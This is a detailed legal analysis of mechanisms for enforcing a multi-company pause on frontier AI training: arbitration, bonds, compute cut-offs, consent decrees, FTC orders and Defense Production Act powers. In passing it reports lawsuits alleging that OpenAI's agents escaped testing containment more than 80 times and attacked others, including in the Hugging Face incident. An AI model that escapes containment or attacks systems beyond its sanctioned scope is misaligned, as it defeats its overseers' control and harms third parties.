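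The signatories could instead agree to arbitration, in which a private panel decides the dispute. They could keep computing logs out of the public record and choose arbitrators who understand training runs. Under suitable rules, an emergency arbitrator could be in place within days and order a temporary halt.

An arbitrator cannot seize money or jail anyone. If a company that broke the pause ignored the arbitrator's ruling, the other companies would have to ask a court to confirm it, and a court can refuse to confirm a ruling that would enforce an illegal agreement. Arbitration therefore changes who hears the technical evidence first, but the companies would still need government approval.

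Rivals might also be slow to use either procedure. A company that sues has to open some of its own records, and each signatory might worry about what the defector's lawyers would find. A rival could instead resume its own training, which would be quicker and would reveal nothing. The auditor, or another party without a competing product, would be a more reliable claimant.

### How large a bond, and whose money

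A bond avoids the problem of collecting after a breach, because a neutral party already holds the money. Cartels used forfeitable deposits more than a century ago. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Continental Wall Paper Company v. Louis Voight and Sons Company* (1909) describes more than thirty companies that combined to sell their wallpaper through one agent. They produced over 98% of the country's wallpaper, according to allegations that the agent had to accept as true for the ruling. Each paid into a common pool in proportion to its factories' capacity, and forfeited the money if it broke the agreement, competed with the others or sold at a different price. Under a standard contract, manufacturers also deposited their shares in the selling company as security.

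In the case, the selling company sued a customer over an unpaid bill of $56,762.10, and the Court refused to help it collect because the prices and terms came from the illegal scheme. The Court did not rule on the pool. But once a scheme's members have deposited their money, they can be punished without a court, as long as everyone accepts the decision of whoever holds the deposits. That makes a bond attractive for a pause, and it would also make an antitrust official suspicious of one.

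With a bond, the defector would have to sue to get its money back. If the pause were unapproved, that suit might have to rely on an illegal agreement, and the court might refuse to help the defector too. The signatories should not count on this, because the defector might sue under the antitrust laws instead. Few banks would agree to hold the deposits, since the arrangement could make them defendants. If the pause were approved, the defector would argue that forfeiting the whole bond was a penalty, since the rule against unreasonably large sums still applies to money paid in advance.

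The size of the bond depends mostly on how good the monitoring is. A bond makes collection nearly certain. If each remaining step still has the earlier 80% chance of success, the chance that the company pays rises from about 51% to 64%. For a six-month breach, that reduces the necessary penalty from about $6.8 billion to $5.5 billion. The table uses the same illustrative gain of $583 million a month.

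| Months before someone stops the company | Chance that it loses the bond | Bond per company | Total for five companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80% | $2.2 billion | $10.9 billion |
| 6 | 64% | $5.5 billion | $27.3 billion |
| 6 | 50% | $7 billion | $35 billion |
| 12 | 50% | $14 billion | $70 billion |

A $2.2 billion bond seems feasible for the largest developers, while $14 billion would probably exclude some of the companies that the pause needs.

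A developer could post the bond in cash or government securities. It would keep the interest and lose only the difference between that interest and what it pays for capital. If the difference were four percentage points, a $7 billion deposit would cost $280 million a year, or about two weeks of the illustrative gain. A bank could instead issue a standby letter of credit, which is a promise to pay when the bank receives a specified document, such as the auditor's certificate of breach.

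An insurer could also provide a surety bond. Chambers' *Real Estate 2026* (2026) describes how, in construction, the surety guarantees that a contractor will finish a project and covers the additional costs if it does not. A surety could not restore a broken pause, so it would only pay money. It would normally seek repayment from the company it backed, so the company would still bear the loss if it had the money. A surety with billions at risk would also want to inspect the developer's training records, which would provide another check on compliance.

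A developer short of cash could pledge its own shares, much as the wallpaper makers pledged their shares in the selling company. Suppose a company worth $700 billion pledged 1% of its stock, or $7 billion. If secretly training a better model raised the company's value by a fifth, the pledged shares would be worth $8.4 billion, so a more profitable breach would bring a larger penalty. Rivals should not receive the shares, since competitors that own stakes in one another have less reason to compete. A neutral holder could sell them and distribute the money.

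Who receives the money affects both how honestly companies report breaches and whether a court will enforce the payment. If the money goes to the other signatories, they have a reason to report a breach, and the payment looks like compensation, which makes a court less likely to reject it as a penalty. But a company might then profit more from accusing a rival than from building a better model. If the money goes to a safety charity, nobody has that incentive, but a judge would ask why a charity that lost nothing should receive billions of dollars.

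A reasonable compromise would pay the signatories only their estimated loss, since a larger amount would be hard to defend in a contract between companies. An auditor and arbitrators who gain nothing from either outcome would decide whether a company had broken the contract.

A larger bond might be enforceable if it were promised to the government. According to the Compute Law Blog, the boards that hear disputes over federal construction contracts ask whether the loss was uncertain or hard to prove, whether the parties meant to fix it in advance, and whether the amount is reasonable compared with the presumable loss. The government could claim to speak for the public, and the harm from an unsafe model is hard to estimate. Paying the government rather than competitors would also ease the antitrust problem. The government would still need authority to make such a contract, and developers would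 need a reason to sign it.

The companies would also need to persuade their directors. Holland & Knight's lawyers list fiduciary duties and the allocation of liability among the risks of a pacing agreement. A board that put $7 billion at stake would want to show shareholders what the company received in return, and its best answer would be that every rival had posted the same bond.

### Cutting off a defector's computing power

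Financial penalties may not stop a company that believes it is about to win the AI race. But many developers rent some of the computing power they need for training or buy chips from a few suppliers. The signatories might ask those suppliers to suspend service and sales to any company that an auditor finds in breach. This would directly affect the training run and be much quicker than a lawsuit.

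Such an agreement would also look like a group boycott, in which companies jointly refuse to deal with another. An early note in the Michigan Law Review, *Antitrust Laws*, describes the Supreme Court's decision on Klor's, a shop whose suppliers agreed to sell it appliances only on highly unfavourable terms, if at all. A trial judge had dismissed the case as a "purely private quarrel" because hundreds of other local dealers sold the same brands. The Supreme Court reversed, treating group boycotts as unduly restrictive by their nature. A defector could use the same reasoning even if customers had plenty of other AI models to choose from.

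*American Medical Association v. United States* (1943) is closer to the AI case, because the boycotters claimed to be upholding standards. Group Health, a cooperative in Washington, employed doctors on a salary. The association and its local society conspired to stop doctors from working for it or consulting with its staff, and to stop hospitals from providing facilities for its patients. AI developers need computing power roughly as those doctors needed hospital beds. The U.S. Supreme Court held that Group Health was engaged in trade, which the Sherman Act protects, and upheld the convictions.

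A milder sanction, such as suppliers agreeing to charge a defector more, would carry a similar risk. The coal clause in *Kaiser Steel* only made some purchases more expensive, and the U.S. Supreme Court noted that opponents had attacked it and its predecessors as a group boycott.

A supplier acting alone has much more freedom than companies acting together. A cloud provider could write its own terms that let it suspend any customer that an auditor found in breach of an approved pause. If several providers did so after discussing it with one another or with the signatories, a plaintiff would argue that they had agreed to act together. The provider might also be a signatory that competes with the customer. Google, for example, rents out computing power and sells its own models, so it would gain if a rival lost access.

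Approval could cover a joint cut-off of a company that broke the pause if the agreement spelled it out. A general clause allowing "appropriate measures" would invite a dispute over whether it covered a cut-off. The suppliers should also join the agreement, since only those who have followed its terms can rely on the defence. Above all, the Attorney General would have to find that nothing less anticompetitive would work. Opponents would propose a bond, a daily charge or an injunction instead, and the signatories would have to explain why these were not enough.

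The terms could make that finding easier by limiting the cut-off to training clusters. A defector may use the same cloud contract to run models for existing customers, who have done nothing wrong. An approved term could suspend only the capacity used for the disputed run, for a fixed number of days, while arbitrators heard the case.

A defector might sue its supplier for breaking the cloud contract. Section 708's breach-of-contract defence could help the supplier, but only if the breach "was caused predominantly by action taken during an emergency" to carry out the agreement. The section does not define an emergency. A supplier could probably meet the test if agents from the forbidden run were attacking other companies, but perhaps not if the run was merely larger than the limit. Writing a right of suspension into the cloud contract from the start would be safer.

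The same defence would be little help to the defector if its fellow signatories sued. The defector would have to show that carrying out the agreement was the main cause of its breach, and a forbidden training run violates the agreement. But if a plan of action allowed emergency work, such as training a model to stop an attack by escaped AI agents, a company later accused by rivals of training more than the emergency required could plausibly use the defence. The plan should therefore say who declares an emergency and when it ends.

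Even a lawful cut-off would affect only the computing power that other companies control. A developer with its own data centres could continue a training run on chips it already had, and a refusal to sell it more chips would take months to have much effect. The cut-off would work best against companies that rent most of their computing power, so it would bind the signatories unequally unless those with their own data centres posted larger bonds.

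## Would a consent decree hold a company to a pause?

A consent decree is a settlement that a court enters as its own order. A company that breaks a contract owes damages, but a judge can fine a company that breaks a consent decree until it complies. FEMA's rule lets a company leave a Section 708 agreement on written notice. Under a decree, the company would have to ask the judge to change the order and, under *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992), show that the facts or the law had changed significantly. A decree could therefore stop a company from openly withdrawing, which Section 708 cannot. But a court enters a decree only to settle a lawsuit, so somebody first needs a legal claim against the company.

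### From complaint to contempt

To get a consent decree, a plaintiff, often a government, files a complaint, and the two sides negotiate terms and ask a judge to approve them. In a federal antitrust case, the Justice Department must also publish the proposed decree and take comments for 60 days. Approval can be slow even when both sides want it. In July 1994, the department sued Microsoft over Windows licensing and settled the same day. One judge rejected the deal as too weak, an appeals court overruled him, and a second judge entered the decree 13 months after the settlement.

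If the company later breaks the decree, the plaintiff asks the judge to hold it in contempt. The plaintiff normally has to prove the breach by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the "more likely than not" used in most civil cases. The Justice Department now writes the lower standard into its antitrust decrees, and a pause decree could do the same. The decree's wording matters even more, because the Supreme Court held in *Taggart v. Lorenzen* (2019) that a judge should not find civil contempt where there is a fair ground of doubt about whether the order barred the conduct. A compute limit would leave much less doubt than OpenAI's "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)".

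Judges use two kinds of fine in civil contempt. A coercive fine grows until the company obeys. A judge could charge $40 million a day, about twice the illustrative daily gain, and double the daily amount every week, so continuing a training run would soon cost the company more than it gained. A compensatory fine repays the plaintiff's loss. It would do little about a run that finished before anyone noticed, because a state suing for the public would struggle to quantify its loss.

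To punish a finished breach more heavily, a court usually has to use criminal contempt, which carries the protections of a criminal trial. In *United Mine Workers v. Bagwell* (1994), the Supreme Court threw out $52 million in contempt fines against a union because no jury had heard the case. The parties can avoid some of this by writing daily penalties into the decree, as is common when companies settle pollution cases with the government. These penalties should be easier to defend than the liquidated damages that rivals might promise one another, because a government is allowed to set penalties as a deterrent.

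Rivals could not enforce the decree themselves. The Supreme Court said in *Blue Chip Stamps v. Manor Drug Stores* (1975) that people who are not parties to a consent decree cannot enforce it, even if the parties meant it to benefit them. A developer that was still observing the pause would have to persuade the plaintiff to act, and a new attorney general might have other priorities.

### How an FTC order differs

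The FTC can settle a case with its own consent order, which doesn't need a judge's approval. The commissioners vote on the order and take public comments for 30 days, and it usually lasts 20 years. If the company breaks the order, the government can sue it in federal court for civil penalties under 15 U.S.C. 45(l). In January 2025, the FTC set the maximum at $53,088 per violation, and each day of a continuing failure to obey counts as a separate violation.

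A year of daily penalties for a single forbidden training run would come to $19.4 million, about what the company in the worked example gains in a day. The FTC would therefore want to count violations another way, such as treating each misled subscriber as one violation. Penalties for about 132,000 subscribers would then reach the $7 billion needed to deter a six-month breach if the company had an even chance of being penalized.

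Judges have let the government count each prohibited act as a separate violation, but they don't have to impose the maximum penalty for each one. In *United States v. Reader's Digest Association* (1981), an appeals court accepted nearly 18 million sweepstakes mailings as separate violations. The penalty was $1.75 million, or about ten cents a mailing.

An FTC order also has to be specific. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), an appeals court struck down an order requiring a medical laboratory to run a reasonable data-security programme, because the order did not specify what the company had to do. An order to train models only with "adequate safeguards" could fail for the same reason.

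### Which lawsuit could end in a pause?

The Supreme Court set the limits on consent decrees in *Local No. 93 v. City of Cleveland* (1986). Black and Hispanic firefighters had sued the city for discrimination, and the two sides agreed on a promotion plan, though the firefighters' union objected. The Court upheld the decree, holding that a consent decree may grant more than the judge could have ordered after a trial. But it must resolve a real dispute within the court's jurisdiction, fall within the general scope of the complaint, and further the aims of the law behind the complaint without conflicting with that law.

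Antitrust law could hardly support a consent decree that imposed an industry-wide pause. The Sherman Act is meant to stop competitors from agreeing to limit competition, so a decree that made five competitors pause together would conflict with it. Antitrust decrees have kept single companies out of a business. For example, a 1956 decree confined AT&T largely to regulated telephone service, which kept it from selling computers commercially for more than 25 years. But the government sought that decree to protect competition from AT&T, and a pause covering every leading developer could not be justified that way.

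Consumer-protection and nuisance law fit better, and several plaintiffs were trying them in the autumn of 2026. California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it was testing its models under strict control while missing signs that agents had escaped. It also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from practices the state calls risky, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

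A settlement of that case could plausibly halt the testing of new models until an outside evaluator confirmed that OpenAI could contain them, since the alleged harm came from testing. A cap on all large training runs would be harder to include. The complaint mentions recursive self-improvement, but as a reason safeguards matter.

Other plaintiffs have asked for more:

- Florida sued OpenAI in June. On 28 September it asked a judge to stop the company from developing models without third-party guardrails, as Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reported.
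- Arkansas was one of eight states that sued OpenAI separately in October. Stan (2026), in *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*, reports that it wants $10,000 per violation and a pause on advanced model testing.
- Four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco on 12 November. They want an immediate ban on developing or deploying any system more capable than each company's best current model, according to Athrappully (2026), in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*.

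The nonprofits are asking a judge to impose something very close to a pause agreement. If all five companies settled on those terms, the nonprofits could bring the contempt motions, and they have no competing product to protect. But the companies have little reason to settle unless they expect to lose. California's unfair competition law lets private plaintiffs sue only if they have lost money or property, which for an advocacy group usually means the staff time and funds it spent responding to the conduct. The companies will certainly dispute that the nonprofits meet this requirement.

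Computer-intrusion law is narrower. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a victim sue for damages and an injunction, but it covers intentional access, and OpenAI would deny that it intended its agents to attack anyone. That defence may be weakening. Athrappully notes that the nonprofits cite a California law that bars a developer from arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously. Ferguson, the FTC chairman, takes a similar view of who is responsible. The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* quotes him as saying that if a person tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. Even so, an intrusion claim would support a decree about containing agents much better than one about training, because training a model does not involve breaking into anyone's computer.

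State AI law offers the most direct claim but the smallest penalty. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A company that wrote a pause into its framework and secretly trained anyway would violate the act. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which the company in the worked example would earn back in about 75 minutes. The company could also revise its framework to remove the pause, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The claim could still be useful as the basis for a decree in which the company agreed not to revise that part of the framework.

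A weakness of all the state suits is that each can lead to a settlement only with the company it names. OpenAI has objected to being singled out. Its spokesman told the Associated Press that California appeared to target the company over a problem every major laboratory has identified, and he asked Florida for rules covering the whole industry. The objection is self-interested, but Favaro and Clark raised the same difficulty about pausing alone. OpenAI might accept a decree whose limits took effect only once its main rivals were under equivalent orders.

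A state can sometimes get promises without suing. In October 2025 the California Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the state had secured safety concessions from OpenAI while investigating its corporate restructuring. A year later the office accused OpenAI of prioritising growth over safety.

### Whether a decree would stop outsiders from suing

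A consent decree would give the companies much less protection from antitrust suits than Section 708 would. The Supreme Court observed in *Broadcast Music v. CBS* (1979) that a consent judgment does not protect a defendant from liability to outsiders, even for conduct the decree contemplates. The Court also said in *Local No. 93* that two parties cannot settle a third party's claims. The subscribers in *Buist* could therefore still sue over a pause that a decree required.

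One state's settlement does not bind other states either. Florida and New Mexico refused to join an $18 billion settlement with Meta over children's safety, according to Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*.

The antitrust risk depends on the form of the decree. If one state settled with one developer, there would be no agreement between competitors that could violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act. A single decree signed by five developers would look much more like such an agreement, and a plaintiff would argue that they had used the lawsuit to get a restraint they already wanted. A developer that fought the case and lost would probably be safer from antitrust claims than one that settled, because a judge would have imposed the halt.

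### How long enforcement took in three cases

Facebook settled with the FTC over its privacy promises, and the order became final in August 2012. The FTC later alleged that Facebook began breaking the order that December, when the company removed a notice telling users that their friends' apps could collect their data. The FTC did not announce an investigation until March 2018, after newspapers reported that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of users. The FTC announced a $5 billion penalty in July 2019, and a judge approved it in April 2020.

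Live Nation, a concert promoter, merged with the ticket seller Ticketmaster in 2010 under a decree that forbade it to retaliate against venues that used other ticket sellers. By April 2018 the press was reporting that the Justice Department was looking into complaints. In December 2019 the department said Live Nation had repeatedly broken the decree. The company did not admit this but accepted changes to the decree, which a judge approved in January 2020. The changes extended it by five and a half years, added an outside monitor and set a $1 million penalty for each future violation. In May 2024 the department sued to break up Live Nation, alleging among other things that it still threatened venues.

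Microsoft's decree barred it from making computer manufacturers license other products to get Windows, but allowed it to develop "integrated products". In October 1997 the Justice Department asked a judge to hold Microsoft in contempt for requiring manufacturers to take its web browser, and to fine it $1 million a day. The judge declined to find contempt because the term "integrated products" was ambiguous, but he ordered Microsoft to offer Windows without the browser while the case continued. An appeals court overturned that order in June 1998, finding that Windows and the browser probably were an integrated product. By then the department had filed a new antitrust case.

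| Case | Order in force | Enforcement under way | Outcome | Months from enforcement to outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | August 2012 | March 2018 | $5 billion penalty, July 2019 | 16 (25 to court approval) |
| Live Nation | July 2010 | April 2018 | Longer decree, January 2020 | 21 |
| Microsoft | August 1995 | October 1997 | Government lost, June 1998 | 8 |

All of these cases took more than six months, even counting only from when officials were already acting. Facebook's took more than six and a half years from the first alleged breach. The 24-month row of the worked example, with its $28 billion penalty at even odds, is therefore closer to what happened. On the same assumptions, Facebook's penalty, about 9% of its 2018 revenue, would deter a breach of only about four months, and Meta's $18 billion settlement would deter one of about 15 months.

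A pause decree might do better than these three. Officials in the Facebook case learned about the breach from newspapers, but a monitor inside the company might have told them within weeks. Microsoft won because its decree had an exception broad enough to defeat the rule. Careful drafters could avoid that problem by specifying a compute limit and the evidence that proves a breach. Judges can also act within days when they think a delay would cause irreparable harm. With a good monitor, a clear limit and a coercive fine, stopping a run that is still going within six months looks achievable.

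The 2026 cases suggest some caution about how quickly legal action would work. California opened its investigation in September and sued two months later, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. That is fast for a state, but the suit came four months after the attack and only began the case. Florida's request for a temporary order was still pending in mid-November, about seven weeks after it was filed, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

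### Treating a broken pledge as deception

If a company has made only a public pledge to pause, the government's main option is to argue that breaking the pledge deceived people. Under the FTC's policy, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. A company that said it was pausing while it secretly trained a larger model would have made a false statement about its own conduct, which is a clear case of deception.

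The company would argue that the statement made no difference to customers, who subscribe because a model is useful and might welcome a better one. The FTC presumes that express claims made in selling a product matter to buyers, but a blog post about training policy is hardly an advertisement. California's case will test a similar question, since the state says OpenAI's assurances about how it conducted tests misled customers and the public. If that theory succeeds, it would be easy to extend to a false claim of pausing.

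The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception. It got no money from Facebook in 2012, and Facebook paid $5 billion later only because it was accused of breaking the 2012 order. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court also barred the agency from using its main injunction power to recover consumers' money. States can often seek penalties for a first deception. At the $10,000 per violation that Arkansas wants, reaching $7 billion would take 700,000 violations in a state of about three million people.

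Deception law largely doesn't reach a company that announces it is leaving the pause before it resumes training, because the company has told the truth. In February, Anthropic published a policy update that dropped its commitment to pause. The FTC might have a case if a company promised to hold back for a year and never meant to, but it would be difficult to prove what executives intended when they signed. The FTC could also argue that a company treats customers unfairly if it uses a pledge to sell them long subscriptions and then drops the pledge. That claim would probably get the customers a refund without stopping the training run.

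### The FTC's inquiry into AI companies

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, a day after several of them signed the White House accord. According to The Indian Express, the agency had taken early steps before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, and it is examining whether the companies broke the federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices.

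In mid-October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are compulsory requests for evidence. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the demands cover safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the FTC also asked for marketing materials, which suggests it is comparing what the companies told customers with what happened. No complaint or order was known to have followed by early December.

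An order from this inquiry is unlikely to impose a pause. Ferguson has said he is suspicious of companies that ask for regulation, and Trump opposes slowing AI down. But the FTC often settles deception cases by forbidding a company to misrepresent the practices at issue. If OpenAI or Anthropic accepted an order against misrepresenting how it develops and tests its models, a later lie about keeping a pause could violate it. The FTC could then seek penalties for the first lie about the pause, instead of starting with a warning. The order would not stop the company from announcing that it was resuming development.

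## Could the government order a company to stop under laws it already has?

Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the President give orders even to companies that have signed no agreement, and wilfully disobeying such an order is a crime. The government could therefore try to use it against a company that had left a pause or never joined one. No administration is known to have used Title I to stop AI development, and lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether it allows that. The same powers would also let a President order a company to do the work that a pause forbids.

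### The three powers in Title I

Section 4511 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code gives the President three powers. The first lets the government require a company to fill its orders before other customers' orders. According to *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026), defence buyers use this power regularly, including for software and computer services. The second lets the President require a company to accept and perform a contract that he considers necessary for national defence, if he finds the company capable of the work. The third lets him issue allocation orders, which "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks national defence requires.

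Only the allocation power could plausibly forbid a training run. Priority contracts might delay one, but only if the government paid for so much of the developer's computing capacity that too little remained for training.

### Does allocating computing power include forbidding its use?

The Act's wording gives the government a good argument. A developer's data centres are facilities, and the Act's definition of services includes the development of a critical technology item, which Rozenshtein thinks the government could apply to training a model. The Commerce Department's rules for Title I provide for two relevant types of allocation order. A directive can make a company stop producing an item or stop using a facility for a particular purpose. An allotment sets the maximum quantity of a material, service or facility that may go to a specific use, so an allotment of computing power for training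 would closely resemble the compute limit in a pause agreement.

This reading has some history behind it. In 1950 the National Production Authority, which ran industrial controls during the Korean War, used the new Act to ban companies from starting to build places of amusement, to save materials for defence.

But allocating something usually means dividing it among users. The amusement ban left more steel for other builders. In the same war the government rationed aluminium and copper between military and civilian factories, and during the COVID-19 pandemic it redirected vaccines and test kits to domestic use. A halt to training would leave chips idle without supplying them to anyone else. The Commerce Department's rules also allow allocation only where priority contracts cannot meet a defence need or would badly disrupt the civilian economy. The department could amend those rules, though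 a court would expect it to explain the change.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), an order that controlled the general distribution of a material would need two further findings. The material must be scarce and essential to national defence, and the government must have no other way to meet defence needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. Advanced chips might pass the first test. Passing the second depends on the military wanting the chips, and in a pause it might not. Officials could argue that an order to a few named developers does not control a whole market and so needs neither finding.

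A President could avoid part of this problem by diverting the computing power instead of idling it, for example by ordering each large developer to reserve most of its training capacity for finding and repairing weaknesses in military and civilian networks. That order would allocate computing power, and it would leave too little for the forbidden runs. The repair work would have to be real, because a judge who thought it was a pretext would probably treat the order as a ban. The order would also have to cover new and rented capacity, or the developers could train elsewhere.

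James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court whose work Rozenshtein cites, has found that officials have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War. With so little precedent, a court's ruling would depend heavily on the facts. A court might well accept a 60-day diversion order issued while escaped agents were attacking hospitals or power companies. An indefinite halt across the industry, based on what future models might do, would be much harder to defend as allocation.

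### The order that closed the gold mines

The closest American precedent for a compulsory halt is Limitation Order L-208, which the War Production Board issued in October 1942. Gold mines were using miners, machinery and supplies that copper and other essential mines lacked, and the war effort did not need gold. The board ordered the mines it considered nonessential to close within 60 days, except for work needed to preserve them, and kept the order in place until mid-1945.

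The board relied on a wartime law that let the President allocate scarce materials and facilities. Congress used almost the same words in the Defense Production Act eight years later, after officials had used them to shut down most of an industry. This is probably the best historical argument that the power to allocate can include the power to stop an activity. The argument is weaker for an AI pause because the gold order was meant to release workers and equipment for other uses, whereas a pause is meant to prevent the activity itself.

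Several mine owners sued for compensation. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Supreme Court held that the government owed them nothing, because it had not occupied or used the mines and the restriction was a temporary wartime measure. Justice Harlan dissented, arguing that the government had in effect taken the mines for a time.

An AI developer would have a weaker claim than the mine owners, because it could keep selling its existing models. The Supreme Court also held in *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002) that a 32-month ban on building near Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, though it suggested that judges should be sceptical of bans lasting more than a year. If the government owed no compensation, an order would avoid the cost of paying five developers to stay in a pause, which might be $35 billion a year.

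### What disobeying would cost a company

Under section 4513, a person who wilfully disobeys a Title I order faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The company in the worked example would earn enough to cover the maximum fine in about 45 seconds.

The real maximum is much higher. A general sentencing law, 18 U.S.C. 3571, lets a federal court fine an offender up to twice its gross gain from the crime, unless calculating the gain would complicate sentencing too much. In the worked example, a six-month breach brings in $3.5 billion, so the fine could reach $7 billion. That is the penalty needed to deter the breach if the company has an even chance of having to pay it.

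Prosecutors would have trouble getting a fine that large. They would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the company disobeyed wilfully, and its lawyers would say it sincerely believed the order was invalid. Under *Southern Union Co. v. United States* (2012), a jury would also have to find the facts behind the larger fine. A company caught before it released the forbidden model might have no gain to double, and the maximum would then fall to $200,000. The prospect of a year in prison for its executives would probably deter that company more than the fine.

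A court order would be quicker than a prosecution. Section 4556 lets the government ask a judge to enforce the Act when a company has broken it or is about to. If the government proves its case, the injunction "shall be granted without bond", so it would not have to put up security. In *Hecht Co. v. Bowles* (1944), the Supreme Court read similar wording in a price-control law as leaving judges some discretion, so a judge could still refuse the injunction. If the judge granted it, a company that kept training would risk the same contempt fines as one that broke a consent decree.

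The government could learn about a forbidden training run through section 4555, which lets it demand reports, inspect records and premises, and subpoena witnesses. Officials must first define the scope and purpose of the inquiry and make sure no agency already has adequate data. Unlike the inspection right in section 708, section 4555 covers companies that have not signed an agreement. President Biden relied on the Act's information-gathering powers in a 2023 order, since rescinded, that required developers to report on their training activities, their safety tests and how they protected model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A similar order could support a pause, though it would not itself restrict training.

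Officials can use these tools to punish violations of the Act and of orders issued under it. Breaking a voluntary agreement with rival companies is not in itself such a violation, so officials would generally need to issue an allocation order before they could use the tools against a signatory's training run.

### Protection for a company that obeys

Section 4557 protects companies that comply with an order under the Act. According to Haynes Boone, an American law firm, it provides that no person "shall be held liable for damages or penalties" for acts that result directly or indirectly from complying, even if a court later holds the order invalid.

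Section 708's defence depends partly on what officials did, but a company under an allocation order would only have to show that it was following the order. The order's protection applies whichever law the plaintiff sues under, so it should cover the state consumer-protection claims that the antitrust defence might not. A plaintiff could still ask a court to set the order aside, but could not collect damages for the months when the company obeyed it.

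The order would also bind developers that had refused to sign, so a start-up covered by the order's limit could not overtake the leaders while they held back. Developers outside American jurisdiction would remain free to continue.

Cautious companies might therefore prefer an order to an agreement, and they could ask the government for one together. Under the *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine, which comes from two Supreme Court cases of the 1960s, antitrust law generally does not punish competitors for jointly lobbying the government, even if they ask it to restrict their own market. The doctrine would protect a joint request for an order, but not an agreement to hold back while the government considered the request.

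The protection would not extend to work a company paused beyond what the order covered. In *Hercules Inc. v. United States* (1996), which arose from claims over the herbicide Agent Orange, the Supreme Court held that section 4557 gives companies a defence but does not oblige the government to reimburse them if they pay claims anyway. A company's lawyers would want a written order, though an informal request from an official might be enough to gain the protection. In 1976 a federal appeals court excused McDonnell Douglas for delivering airliners late after officials had pressed it, largely through informal requests, to put military work first.

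### Title I may expire on 11 December

Title I of the Defense Production Act is temporary, because section 4564 ends most of the Act's powers on a fixed date unless Congress extends them. That date was 30 September 2026, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft of 2 August, would have moved it to 11 December. Trump signed the stopgap spending law on 2 September, and GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* gives 11 December as that law's end date. On 22 October he used the Act to open up funding for oil projects, according to Reuters' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*. That funding power expires on the same date as Title I, so the extension evidently became law.

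Title I was therefore in force in early December but was due to expire within days. Trapnell (2026) reported on 30 November, in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, that Congress had not yet extended government funding again. One senator expected a measure lasting until February or March. Congress could renew the Act in that measure, as it did in September, but it has let the Act lapse before. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts two lapses in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and in the autumn of 2025.

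The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) confirms that section 708 and the protection in section 4557 do not expire. The subpoena and injunction powers do expire. After a lapse, officials could still approve a pause but could no longer use Title I to compel one. According to Haynes Boone, contracts and other obligations that companies had entered into under the Act would survive. A company under a stop order has not entered into any such obligation, so it would argue that it could resume training on the day the Act lapsed.

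A bill before Congress, the DPA Modernization Act, would extend the expiring powers to September 2031 and limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A House committee approved it 41 to 0 in April, but by mid-August the Senate had no companion bill. The new limit might not constrain a President much, since he can declare a national emergency himself, though he would have to announce that AI development had become one.

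### How the courts might limit an order

If Title I lapsed or did not cover a halt, the President would have little else to rely on. In April 1952 Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him, six to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, because neither a statute nor the Constitution gave him that power. The Defense Production Act then let the President requisition property, but Truman had not followed the required procedure. Congress let that power expire in 1953, so officials could not now use the Act to seize a data centre.

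The Court has also read emergency statutes narrowly in recent years. In 2021 it blocked a federal ban on evictions that health officials had based on their power to stop the spread of disease. In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), it held that a power to "waive or modify" student-loan rules in an emergency did not allow the government to cancel about $430 billion of debt. In February 2026 it struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. The Court expects Congress to use clear language when it grants vast economic power, and the power to halt frontier AI would be vast. Rozenshtein thinks the tariff ruling would therefore help a company resist broad uses of Title I.

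The government would reply that Congress wrote the Act to let Presidents direct industry. That is a fair answer, and Rozenshtein accepts that Congress clearly authorised some compulsion. It works best for orders like those officials have issued before, such as those temporarily diverting capacity to defence work.

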